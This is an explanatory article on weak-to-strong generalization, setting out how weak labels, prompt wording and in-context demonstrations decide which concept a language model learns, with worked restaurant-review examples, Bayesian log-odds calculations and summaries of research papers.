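# How prompts and in-context examples shape what a language model learns from weak labels

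## Weak labels, prompts and the concepts that can explain a label

A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "positive" for an admiring film review. Weak labels come from an imperfect source, such as a small model, a rule of thumb (a heuristic) or a person without expertise. Researchers use them because good labels are expensive. Several rules can usually account for the same weak labels, and a language model that learns from them may not learn the rule its trainers intended. The wording around the examples can affect which rule it learns, and is easy to change.

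Suppose a website has a supervisor sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative ones. The supervisor tends to mark reviews positive if they mention the ambiance (decor, lighting, the mood of the room) and negative if they don't. For a while nobody notices, because diners who describe the decor have mostly enjoyed themselves. Then the supervisor marks this review positive: "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses this sentence as a toy example and gives it two stars out of five.

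CEBaB is a collection of 15,089 restaurant reviews. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to write the rest by changing one aspect of the dining experience in a review and keeping everything else the same. Five crowdworkers then labeled each text's food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or not mentioned, and gave the text an overall rating. Because the collection records whether a text mentions ambiance separately from its overall rating, researchers can see which of the two a model follows.

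Some invented numbers show why the supervisor's habit matters. Take 100 reviews, half of them from happy diners:

| Kind of review | Number | Weak label "positive" | Weak label "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy diner, mentions ambiance | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Unhappy diner, no mention of ambiance | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Happy diner, no mention of ambiance | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Unhappy diner, mentions ambiance | 10 | 8 | 2 |

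The rule "positive sentiment" agrees with 84 of these labels, and the rule "mentions ambiance" agrees with 96. Positive sentiment is the intended concept, the one the labels were meant to convey. Mention of ambiance is a rival concept, another rule that fits the weak labels at least as well. Both are latent concepts if the model learning from the labels already has some internal representation of them. Any large language model presumably does, because its training text includes many descriptions of happy diners and of restaurant ambiance.

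The supervisor's 16 mistakes do damage because they follow a pattern. If they were random, "positive sentiment" would still agree with 84 labels and "mentions ambiance" with only about 70, so the rival concept would be no threat. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses separate error terms for label noise and for spurious correlations, which are associations that hold in the training data and fail elsewhere. A rival concept can also fit the labels when none of them are wrong. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) produced the ambiance shortcut by removing the CEBaB reviews that broke the pattern, so that the remaining labels were correct but also fitted the wrong rule.

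### The weak-to-strong experiment

The case for studying weak labels in AI safety runs roughly as follows. People train today's models by judging their behaviour. If models come to do work that people cannot properly check, human judgements become weak labels, and no budget will buy better ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, proposed an analogy that researchers can test now, with a small model in place of the fallible human. Applied to the reviews, the experiment goes like this:

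1. Train a small language model on reviews with correct labels. Being small, it remains a mediocre judge. It is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label a fresh batch of reviews, and keep its answers, mistakes included. They are the weak labels.
3. Train a much larger model, the strong student, on the fresh reviews with the weak labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

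Experimenters then evaluate all three models on the same test, scoring their answers against correct labels. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor.

Even when trained on correct labels, a small model could easily learn to detect mentions of ambiance instead of judging sentiment. In the invented sample, correct labels also agree with "mentions ambiance" 80 times in 100, and spotting the word "decor" is easier than weighing praise against complaint.

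Actual pairs of models differ widely in size. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), on 8,000 correctly labelled examples. They then used it to supervise Llama-3 8B, which is sixteen times as large. Their research group, EleutherAI, also ran the basic experiment with this pair, and decided when to stop training the student by checking it against further weak labels. Stopping when the student did best on correct labels would have been cheating, because nobody has correct labels in the situation that the experiment imitates.

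The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the test consists of 25 reviews of each of the four kinds in the table. A supervisor with the habits shown there gets the first two kinds right and a fifth of the others, so it scores 60%. If the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 84%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 12/24 = 0.5. The student has recovered half of the gap between its supervisor and what the large model achieves with correct labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it only matched its supervisor. PGR can be negative if the student follows the supervisor's habit more consistently than the supervisor does. A student that always labeled reviews by whether they mention ambiance would be right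 on half of the test, and its PGR would be (50 − 60) / 24, or about −0.42.

PGR is a ratio, so when the supervisor and ceiling score nearly the same, a small change in the student's score can change PGR a lot. EleutherAI therefore set aside four datasets on which all three models were close to perfect. PGR doesn't show which rule the student follows, so Burns and colleagues also measure agreement, which is how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor. They measure it separately on the examples where the supervisor is wrong. A student that always agreed with its supervisor would have a PGR of exactly 0, even though it had learned to reproduce the labels it was trained on.

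### Why a student might beat its supervisor

That last point makes weak-to-strong generalization a little puzzling, because training rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives the student a head start on the intended concept. A large model that has already trained on an enormous body of text may have a good representation of whether a diner is pleased, but no ready-made representation of one small model's quirks. The weak labels then only need to elicit an ability the model already has.

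This head start is called salience, meaning how readily a pretrained model uses a concept before any training on the task or after a little of it. EleutherAI restates the idea in terms of probability. The labels give more evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. Whether the student learns the heuristics or the truth depends on the relative strength of the evidence and the prior.

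Older work on image and text classifiers uses a similar pair of ideas. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the training labels (its predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it from the input (its availability). They define a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one that matters. Weak labels can create a worse problem, as in the table, where the shortcut is more predictive than the intended concept. A student that went by fit alone would learn the shortcut, since only salience favors the intended concept.

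There is no agreed way to measure salience. Burns and colleagues check whether a simple prompt is enough to get a model to do the task. They also fit a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, without changing the model. If the probe can pick out the concept, the model represents it in an accessible form. A model could have one of these properties without the other, and Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions.

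Burns and colleagues also name two ways the analogy may make the student look better than a future model would. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a human supervisor's errors could be far more salient to them than a small model's errors are to a large model today. Second, the benchmark tasks are ordinary, and pretraining text has very likely covered them in some form. They conjecture that this second advantage inflates the results of prompting more than those of training. Restaurant reviews are a clear example, since the web is full of them, most with a star rating.

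### What a prompt changes and what fine-tuning changes

A pretrained language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This procedure isn't specific to sentiment, but it can be used to classify the sentiment of a review. If the text is the lobster review followed by "Overall, the diner was", whoever runs the model can compare the probabilities of "pleased" and "disappointed" and choose the more probable word. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) classified text in much this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They usually compared the likelihood per token when the candidate answers differed in length, so that long answers were not penalized merely for their length.

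The prompt is the text that the model receives. If the same review is followed by "Does the review mention the ambiance? Answer:", the next-word probabilities give the model's answer to a different question. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) treats this change of prompt as a transformation of the model's internal representation of the same input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a deployed model does not learn from its prompt in the usual machine-learning sense, because its parameters stay frozen while it produces text.

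Brown and colleagues distinguish prompts by the number of worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, each an input with its label, before the input to classify. GPT-3 could usually take between 10 and 100 demonstrations. Few-shot prompting is commonly called in-context learning, but Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, that the word "learning" can mislead. The demonstrations may only specify which of its existing skills the model should apply, without teaching it anything new. That would help when labels are weak, because labels don't have to be as accurate to specify a task as to teach it.

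Unlike a prompt, which affects the model only while it is in the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect persists whatever text comes next. For each review *x* with weak label *y*, training adjusts the weights slightly to lower −log *p*(*y* | *x*), a penalty that grows as the model gives the label less probability, and it repeats this over thousands of reviews. The probability can come from the model's own word predictions or from a classification head, a small new output layer that replaces those predictions with class scores. Mallen and Belrose added a classification head to their Llama models. They could not add one to a commercial model, so they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" instead.

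Zero-shot prompting does not use the weak labels, so it cannot inherit their errors, but someone must be able to describe the intended concept in words that the model handles correctly. Brown and colleagues considered it an advantage of zero-shot prompting that it avoids spurious correlations, except those widespread in the pretraining text. They listed the risk of exploiting spurious features as a drawback of fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting falls between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning, since its demonstrations may also carry weak labels.

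### Where framing can enter

Framing means everything that surrounds the input except its label. The most obvious part is the instruction. "Was this diner satisfied?" names the intended concept, while "Classify this review" doesn't specify one. Framing can also vary more subtly. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (2023) sets a restaurant review in several short stories. In one, the narrator has just eaten, writes the review and then gives a rating. In another, the narrator reads a stranger's review and guesses what rating went with it.

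Demonstrations also frame the input, and they include labels. Of the 100 reviews in the table, 80 fit both rules, so a demonstration drawn from those 80 doesn't distinguish between the rules. About one in three random draws of five demonstrations will contain only such reviews. Among the other 20 reviews, the weak label supports the ambiance rule four times out of five. An experimenter would need to know which labels to distrust to choose better demonstrations.

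A prompt also has a template, the fixed text around the slot for the review, and answer words that stand for the classes. Brown and colleagues preferred meaningful answers such as "True" and "False" to bare digits, whereas Mallen and Belrose used "0" and "1" in their few-shot prompts. Digits don't indicate what the classes are, so the model has to learn this from the demonstrations alone. Templates and answer words also matter in fine-tuning if training uses the model's word predictions, as in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020).

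The prompt used in training can differ from the one used afterwards. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned on inputs that already contained a few demonstrations, to make the task more salient during training. Wichers and colleagues added an instruction to the training prompts that asked for the behaviour the faulty labels reward, then removed it for ordinary use. A strong model can also receive the reviews with their weak labels and a prompt to correct them before training starts. The student then trains on the corrected copy, so the prompt's framing changes its training data even if the student never sees the prompt.

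All of these interventions bear on how far a change of framing changes the concept that the model learns when the supervisor's labels stay fixed. Average accuracy on reviews like the supervisor's own would be a poor measure of this, since four in five of those reviews fit both rules. The evidence has to come from reviews on which the rules disagree, like the one about the lobster.

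## How a prompt and a set of labels together pick out a concept

A model might settle on a concept because it leaned that way to begin with or because the concept fits the labels. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, combines the two:

P(concept | prompt, labels) ∝ P(concept | prompt) × P(labels | concept)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the concept given the prompt, before any labels are seen. The prompt "Was this diner satisfied?" should raise the prior for sentiment and lower it for ambiance. The second factor is the likelihood, the probability that the reviews would have these labels if the concept were the rule behind them. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products of the two factors must be scaled to sum to 1 across all the concepts.

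With only two concepts in contention, it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of their probabilities, and to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log odds of the rival = log odds given the prompt + Σ log [P(label | rival) / P(label | intended)]

The prompt adds one term to the log odds of a concept, and each label adds another. With natural logarithms, the total is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

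### How many labels a prompt is worth

Suppose the weak labels agree with the intended concept on 80% of reviews and with a rival concept on 95%. Read as an exact rule, either concept would give probability zero to the first label that broke it. Each therefore needs a noise rate, the probability that a label departs from the rule, and the best-fitting rates are simply the observed ones, 20% and 5%. The average log probability of a label is then:

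- under the intended concept, 0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20 ≈ −0.50
- under the rival, 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20

So a label favours the rival by about 0.30 nats on average. (The invented restaurant labels, which fit the two rules 84 and 96 times in 100, come to 0.27.) If no label breaks both rules, the 0.30 is made up like this:

| The label agrees with | Share of labels | Evidence for the rival, in nats |
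|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 75% | +0.17 |
| The rival only | 20% | +1.56 |
| The intended concept only | 5% | −2.77 |

Most of the evidence for the rival rule comes from labels like the one on the lobster review, where an unhappy diner mentions the decor and the label is "positive". Labels that fit both rules also favour the rival slightly, because it has fewer exceptions and so gives a higher probability to each label it predicts correctly.

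If a prompt makes the intended concept 1,000 times likelier than the rival, it adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats in favor of the intended concept. Each label favors the rival by 0.30 nats on average, so about 23 labels (6.9 / 0.30) cancel the prompt's effect. If the prompt makes the intended concept a million times likelier, canceling it takes about 46 labels. These are averages, and the actual number could easily be ten higher or lower depending on which labels are drawn. The factors of a thousand and a million are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to them, since making the factor a thousand times larger adds only about 23 labels.

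### In-context learning as inference over concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a pretrained model does something close to this calculation when it processes demonstrations. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

They start from an idealized story about where text comes from. Each document has a latent concept, drawn at random from a prior, which sets how likely one kind of token is to follow another. (Technically, it fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that hops between unobserved states and emits a token from each.) Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from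 the opening, because the concept determines what comes next. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the same skill produces "Polish". The prediction is an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability goes to one concept, and the model behaves as if it had selected that concept.

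A prompt full of examples differs from ordinary text, though, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every join between two examples therefore supplies some misleading evidence. The main theorem applies when the evidence inside an example outweighs the error from the joins. Xie and colleagues measure that evidence by KL divergence, the average log likelihood ratio between the right concept and a competitor. This corresponds to the 0.30 nats above, summed over all the tokens in the example. If the condition holds for every competitor, the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows. The input tokens count as evidence along with the label, so longer examples help.

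The proof also assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept behind the examples occurred in that distribution. The delimiter between examples, such as a line break, must not be much more likely under one concept than under another. Examples must begin roughly the way text usually begins after a delimiter, and every transition must have a nonzero probability under the right concept.

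For weak labels, the most important assumption is that a single concept generated the examples, including their labels. If a supervisor labels by ambiance, the theorem guarantees that the model will identify ambiance as the concept. Xie and colleagues' prompts contain no instruction, but their analysis can easily include one. An instruction is additional text that is more likely under some concepts than others, and the resulting odds serve as the prior for the examples that follow.

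Tests of the theory used small networks pretrained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the pretraining text had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from that text. Other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, although independent pieces of evidence should add up to the same total in any order. A 16-layer network also did better than a 12-layer one (85% against 81%) at the same pretraining loss, which a theory about the pretraining distribution alone cannot explain.

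Researchers still disagree about whether commercial-scale models are Bayesian in this sense. The 2023 survey lists later versions of the theory with weaker assumptions, but *AutoElicit* (2024) relays an argument that language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of its data carries no information. Roughly, as more data arrive, such a learner's predictions should not drift in a direction it could have predicted.

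The log-odds equation can still be a good approximation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered yes-or-no questions in the character of various personas after up to 128 demonstrations. The equation's predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Two of their choices limit what this result shows about prompt wording. In their equation, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations, so overriding a real prompt might take more than the 23 labels given by the simple sum. They also shifted the prior by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, not by varying the instruction.

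### The trouble with thousands of labels

Fine-tuning on weak labels often uses thousands of them. At 0.30 nats each, 5,000 labels provide about 1,500 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds of the rival concept by roughly 10^655, more than any instruction could offset. A student that updated on the labels this way, and had the rival among its concepts, would reproduce nearly all its supervisor's mistakes.

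Yet students often beat their supervisors. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where one was possible. It interprets salience as a prior on the truth and compares the student to a regularized model, whose training includes a penalty that favours some solutions over others. Such penalties are sometimes mathematically equivalent to a prior. But if the worked example described these datasets, the prior would have to favour the truth by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

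It may not describe them, because there may be no rival. If the supervisor's errors follow no rule that the student can represent, they act like random noise, and the intended concept is the best explanation available. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students trained to minimize squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second:

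student's error = its error with correct labels + the representable part of the supervisor's error

The student beats its supervisor when the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent is larger than the error the student would make with correct labels. In two examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, because the student cannot represent the supervisor's largest errors in the first example but can in the second. Unlabelled data is not enough to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two possible truths consistent with the same inputs and weak labels. The student improves on a given supervisor by 3 under one and does worse by 1 under the other.

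This explanation probably weakens as students grow, since a large language model can represent a great many rules. However, a rule that the model can represent can still be hard to fit. Suppose a rule's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. The 1,500 nats from 5,000 labels equal about 2,200 bits, or some 270 characters of plain text. If the supervisor's quirks take even that much longer to describe than the intended concept does, this prior outweighs all 5,000 labels. A half-billion-parameter model could easily have quirks that complicated, so the huge prior odds are less absurd than they look. But a preference for simplicity protects only against complicated rivals, not against a two-word rule like "mentions ambiance".

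The remaining explanation is that training stops before the student fully fits the labels. Burns and colleagues found that some students improve at first and then get worse as they fit the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues from error bounds that the student should not be trained too much. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes how stopping early helps in a simple class of networks. When training stops early, the student has learned the components of the supervisor's predictions that are no more complex than the true function, while its more complex components are still close to their starting values.

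EleutherAI's experiments give the prior interpretation only modest support. If salience is a prior worth trusting, giving more weight to the student's existing predictions should help. EleutherAI replaced the weak labels with the trained student's answers and trained a fresh copy on those, for two rounds. It also fitted simple probes to the student's activations and used them either to relabel the data or to discard examples on which probe and supervisor strongly disagreed. None of this helped consistently. The most promising variant was a training loss that gave half its weight to the student's current answers. It did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, too few to rule out chance. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. It also notes a limit to trusting the prior, which is that after enough rounds of relabelling,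 a student might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task.

### When framing should matter

These explanations imply different roles for prompts. If the supervisor's errors are effectively random, the labels already point to the intended concept, and a good prompt should only reduce the number of labels the student needs to learn it. If the errors follow a complicated rule, the student learns the intended concept mostly because it prefers simpler rules. Framing can help most when the rival concept is simple and salient, but the sum of 23 labels also applies most directly in that case, so the effect of framing should fade quickly. Early stopping would prolong the effect by keeping the student closer to where the prompt started it.

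How well each concept fits the labels matters as much as the number of labels. If the labels agreed with the rival concept 82% of the time instead of 95%, each label would favour it by only 0.03 nats, and the prompt's thousandfold preference for the other concept would outweigh the labels until there were about 240 of them. If both concepts fit equally well, as when every training review that mentions ambiance is also positive, the labels give no evidence for one over the other. On the Bayesian account, the prompt could then determine which concept is chosen, however many labels there were.

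The analysis so far assumes that the prompt changes only the prior. An instruction that describes how the labels are faulty would also change the likelihood, because it explains the labels that disagree with the intended concept. On Xie and colleagues' account, no prompt can select a concept that the model lacks.

### Learning a concept from a flawed teacher

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) adds latent concepts to a mathematical model of weak-to-strong training that is simple enough to solve. The strong model is a mixture of *K* concepts. Given an input *x* (a list of numbers), it uses concept *k* with probability α_k and outputs β_k·x plus some noise, where the direction β_k represents the concept. The supervisor has the right concept, *k\**, but carries it out badly, either because its labels are noisier than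 they should be or because it uses a skewed direction β^w in place of β_k\*.

In the running example, the supervisor, Falcon-7B, answers questions in pirate style but wrongly names John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The strong model, GPT-3.5, can correctly name Paul Newman but doesn't talk like a pirate by default. The aim is for GPT-3.5 to learn the style without the mistake.

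The analysis relies heavily on two assumptions. First, the concepts' directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Second, the supervisor's direction may overlap with the intended concept but not with any of the others, so the supervisor's errors don't resemble any other concept the student represents.

Plain training fits the student to the weak labels while a penalty of strength η holds it near its starting point, the average of its concepts. The trained student's expected direction is

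β = [1/(1+η)] β^w + [η/(1+η)] Σ α_k β_k

This is a compromise between a teacher that makes errors and a student that isn't focused on the intended concept. The two are wrong in different ways, so in general no value of η recovers that concept. Adding more weak labels reduces the random error but not the bias.

A small example shows the extent of this failure. Suppose the student has two equally likely concepts, and the supervisor's direction consists of 0.6 of the intended one and 0.8 of something outside both. The squared distance from the intended direction is then 0.80 for the supervisor and 0.50 for the untrained student. Training with η = 2, the best setting, reduces the student's squared distance to 0.40, but no setting reduces it to zero. The trained student is now closer than both its supervisor and its untrained self, and Somerstep and colleagues consider the second comparison the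 proper test. So the theorem is compatible with the positive PGRs that EleutherAI reports, and concerns the part of the gap that remains.

Somerstep and colleagues propose prompting the untrained strong model with weakly labelled demonstrations and having it write better labels. In their analysis, the error from choosing a wrong concept shrinks at least as fast as

Σ (α_k / α_k\*) e^(−nρ)

where the sum runs over the unintended concepts, *n* is the number of demonstrations and ρ is larger for better supervisors. This is prior odds multiplied by accumulated evidence again, except that here the evidence favours the intended concept.

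This result depends on the assumption about overlap. If the 0.8 of the supervisor's direction that lay outside both concepts lies in the second concept instead, the weak labels are closer to that concept (a squared distance of 0.40) than to the intended one (0.80), and each further demonstration makes the wrong choice more likely. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they assume that weak labels do not match another concept because such labels are "obviously problematic for concept inference". This assumption excludes a supervisor that labels reviews by ambiance.

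### What pretraining supplies

Somerstep and colleagues assume the student already has its concepts. Two theory papers from 2026 examine what pretraining must have done for weak labels to work.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a task in which the correct answer depends on a single direction among very many. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, because its starting point is nearly at right angles to the target and noise swamps the signal. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by a method that finds the direction of greatest variation in unlabelled data. If that direction is close enough to the target, the pull of the truth exceeds the pull of the supervisor's bias. After *T* steps the expected error is at most about

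a^T × (starting bound) + (1 − a^T) × (floor)

where *a* is slightly below 1 and the floor depends on the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps. The influence of the starting point fades exponentially, much as the prompt's does in the worked example. The difference is that the student ends up near the truth, held off only by the floor. How close it must start is uncertain. The proof covers starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the network's activation function, while simulations succeed from as far as about 50 degrees.

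In longer simulations, a well-initialized student's error soon drops below its supervisor's and levels off, but then slowly rises back towards it, which the bound does not account for.

Yao and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong training on 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, all taken during pretraining. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families, and the tasks were to judge which responses are more helpful or more harmless. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Students built on later snapshots did beat it, and then performance levelled off. Success also correlated with how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the pretrained snapshot, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is some of the best evidence that salience, as measured by a probe,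 predicts weak-to-strong generalization. But part of the correlation is unsurprising because the students were also linear layers on top of a frozen model.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) let the student's internal features change during training. The student, which is the strong model, is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the target feature to a subspace of possible directions but has not identified the correct one. They prove that training on a specialized weak model's outputs can find the correct direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the subspace rather than the dimension of the full input. The student also keeps its features for the other tasks, provided those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward.

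In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, weak-to-strong training brought many of the target neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct feature within 10,000 steps, while the neurons for a second task kept their alignment. Standard fine-tuning on nearly correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps, by which point it had pulled many of the second task's neurons towards the first task's feature. The two methods differed in more than their original labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labels' effect. The weak-to-strong version also transformed the labels and drew its inputs from what the strong model produces when queried about the task, which keeps them almost entirely inside the right subspace. Neither paper varies the wording of a prompt, and the closest either comes to using one is this querying, which affects which inputs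 the strong model trains on.

### Where fine-tuning is not Bayesian updating

None of this work directly compares fine-tuning with Bayes' rule, but the details show several differences. In Somerstep and colleagues' formula for plain training, a penalty pulls the student towards its starting point, like a prior. A Bayesian's prior counts for less as labels accumulate, but the formula averages the loss over the labels and keeps the penalty fixed, so the starting point has the same influence after 5,000 labels as after 50. The penalty also pulls towards the average of the concepts. A Bayesian with a separate prior on each concept would come to favour one of them, whereas the trained student ends up somewhere between them.

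Fine-tuning also depends on choices that have no counterpart in Bayes' rule. EleutherAI trained for up to three passes over its data. A Bayesian learns nothing from seeing the same label a second or third time, but each pass changes a network's weights again. Changing the learning rate or stopping sooner also produces a different student model from the same labels. Therefore, neither the figure of 0.30 nats per label nor the crossing point at 23 labels has a fixed equivalent in fine-tuning.

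Finally, Bayes' rule changes the probability of each concept but not the concepts themselves. If a long run of labels favoured ambiance and a later run favoured sentiment, a Bayesian would return to sentiment without having forgotten what it was. By contrast, fine-tuning can alter the features that make up the concepts, as it did to the second task's neurons in Awano and Suzuki's simulation. They describe that loss as irrecoverable in their setting because the training signal contains nothing about the second task that could restore it.

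## Which feature a model follows when its examples fit more than one

When labels fit two concepts equally well, only the model's prior and the prompt determine which one it follows. Researchers can test this without training the model by writing demonstrations in which two features both predict every label, then asking the model to label inputs on which the features disagree.

### One set of labels, two instructions

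Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called AmbiBench on this plan in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. It has six classification tasks in three pairs, and every sentence contains the features for both tasks in a pair. Here is a prompt in AmbiBench's format, with new sentences made from its word lists:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise.

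The snake is in the marsh.
>X
The critic is in the theatre.
>Y
The horse is in the restaurant.
>
```

The two labelled sentences fit the rule "X means an animal" and also the rule "X means an outdoor location". The horse in the restaurant separates them. If the model answers X, it has gone by the animal, and if it answers Y, it has gone by the location. The next prompt has the same sentences and the same labels, but now the right answer is Y:

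```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise.

The snake is in the marsh.
>X
The critic is in the theatre.
>Y
The horse is in the restaurant.
>
```

AmbiBench also has an uninformative instruction, with "category withheld" in place of the feature. The experimenters still choose one of the two features at random as the correct one, so a model that can't tell which should score about 50%. The same is true of the other two pairs, which are the gender of a pronoun and the mention of a religious leader, and proper nouns and negation.

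Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) applied the design to real text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one of their prompts, every demonstration labeled 1 is a positive film review and every one labeled 0 is a negative restaurant review. The test inputs include positive restaurant reviews. A model that labels these 1 is following sentiment, and one that labels them 0 is following topic.

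Each of their prompts had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, with no instruction and bare digits for labels. They scored each feature by the percentage of 1,200 test inputs on which the model's answer agreed with it, averaged over three random draws of demonstrations. Because the two features disagree on every test input, their scores add up to 100%. A score of 50% means the model favored neither feature overall. It could also mean the model gave the same answer every time, since the test set is balanced.

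### What GPT-3 followed by default

Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3. One was davinci, a base model. The other was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. For each dataset they set its own label against a series of rival features, one at a time:

| Texts | The dataset's own label | Rival features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
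|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews (IMDb and Yelp) | Sentiment | Film or restaurant, length, final punctuation mark, the word "food" or "nice", words in capitals | 89% | 97% |
| Comments (CivilComments) | Toxicity | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, words in capitals | 46% | 46% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Whether the first sentence implies the second | Genre, shared words, relative length, negation | 32% | 66% |
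| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | The answer | Question word, shared words, form of the question, passage length | 38% | 73% |

The percentages give the share of test inputs on which the model followed the dataset's own label. Both models strongly favored sentiment, which is encouraging for anyone whose restaurant labels also fit a shortcut, but davinci's preference depended on the rival feature. It followed sentiment on 98% of test reviews when the rival was length or punctuation, but on only 56% when the rival was topic (whether the review concerned a film or a restaurant). The instruction-trained model followed sentiment over topic on 92% of reviews. A shortcut like "mentions ambiance" concerns a review's content, so it is probably closer to topic than to punctuation.

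On sentence pairs and questions, davinci and text-davinci-002 favored opposite features by default. Davinci mostly followed the rival features. When genre and implication pointed to different labels for a sentence pair, it followed genre 88.5% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of instruction training.

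Both versions of GPT-3 are old, but later work with artificial tasks has also found strong defaults. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, a 2026 study of how models represent tasks, used demonstrations that map a pair of numbers to one of them. If [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4, the rule could be "take the first number" or "take the even number". With these demonstrations, the model's accuracy on the even-number rule was 0%. When the second demonstration was instead [3, 4] giving 4, which fits the even-number rule but not the first-number rule, accuracy was 94%. The model could therefore apply the even-number rule, but didn't when the first-number rule also fit.

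One explanation is that models favor simpler rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple and a more complex Boolean function (a rule built from "and", "or" and "not"). The model's answers followed the simple function, although it could learn the complex one when only that one fitted the examples. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) likewise found that models did better on concepts with shorter logical descriptions, much as people do.

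This doesn't obviously fit the reviews. GPT-3 followed sentiment almost every time, even though a rule for a final exclamation mark takes one line of code and nobody can write a short program for sentiment. Perhaps simplicity has to be measured in terms of the concepts a model already has. A model trained on the web may already have sentiment as a single concept, while the last character of a text may rarely be useful to it.

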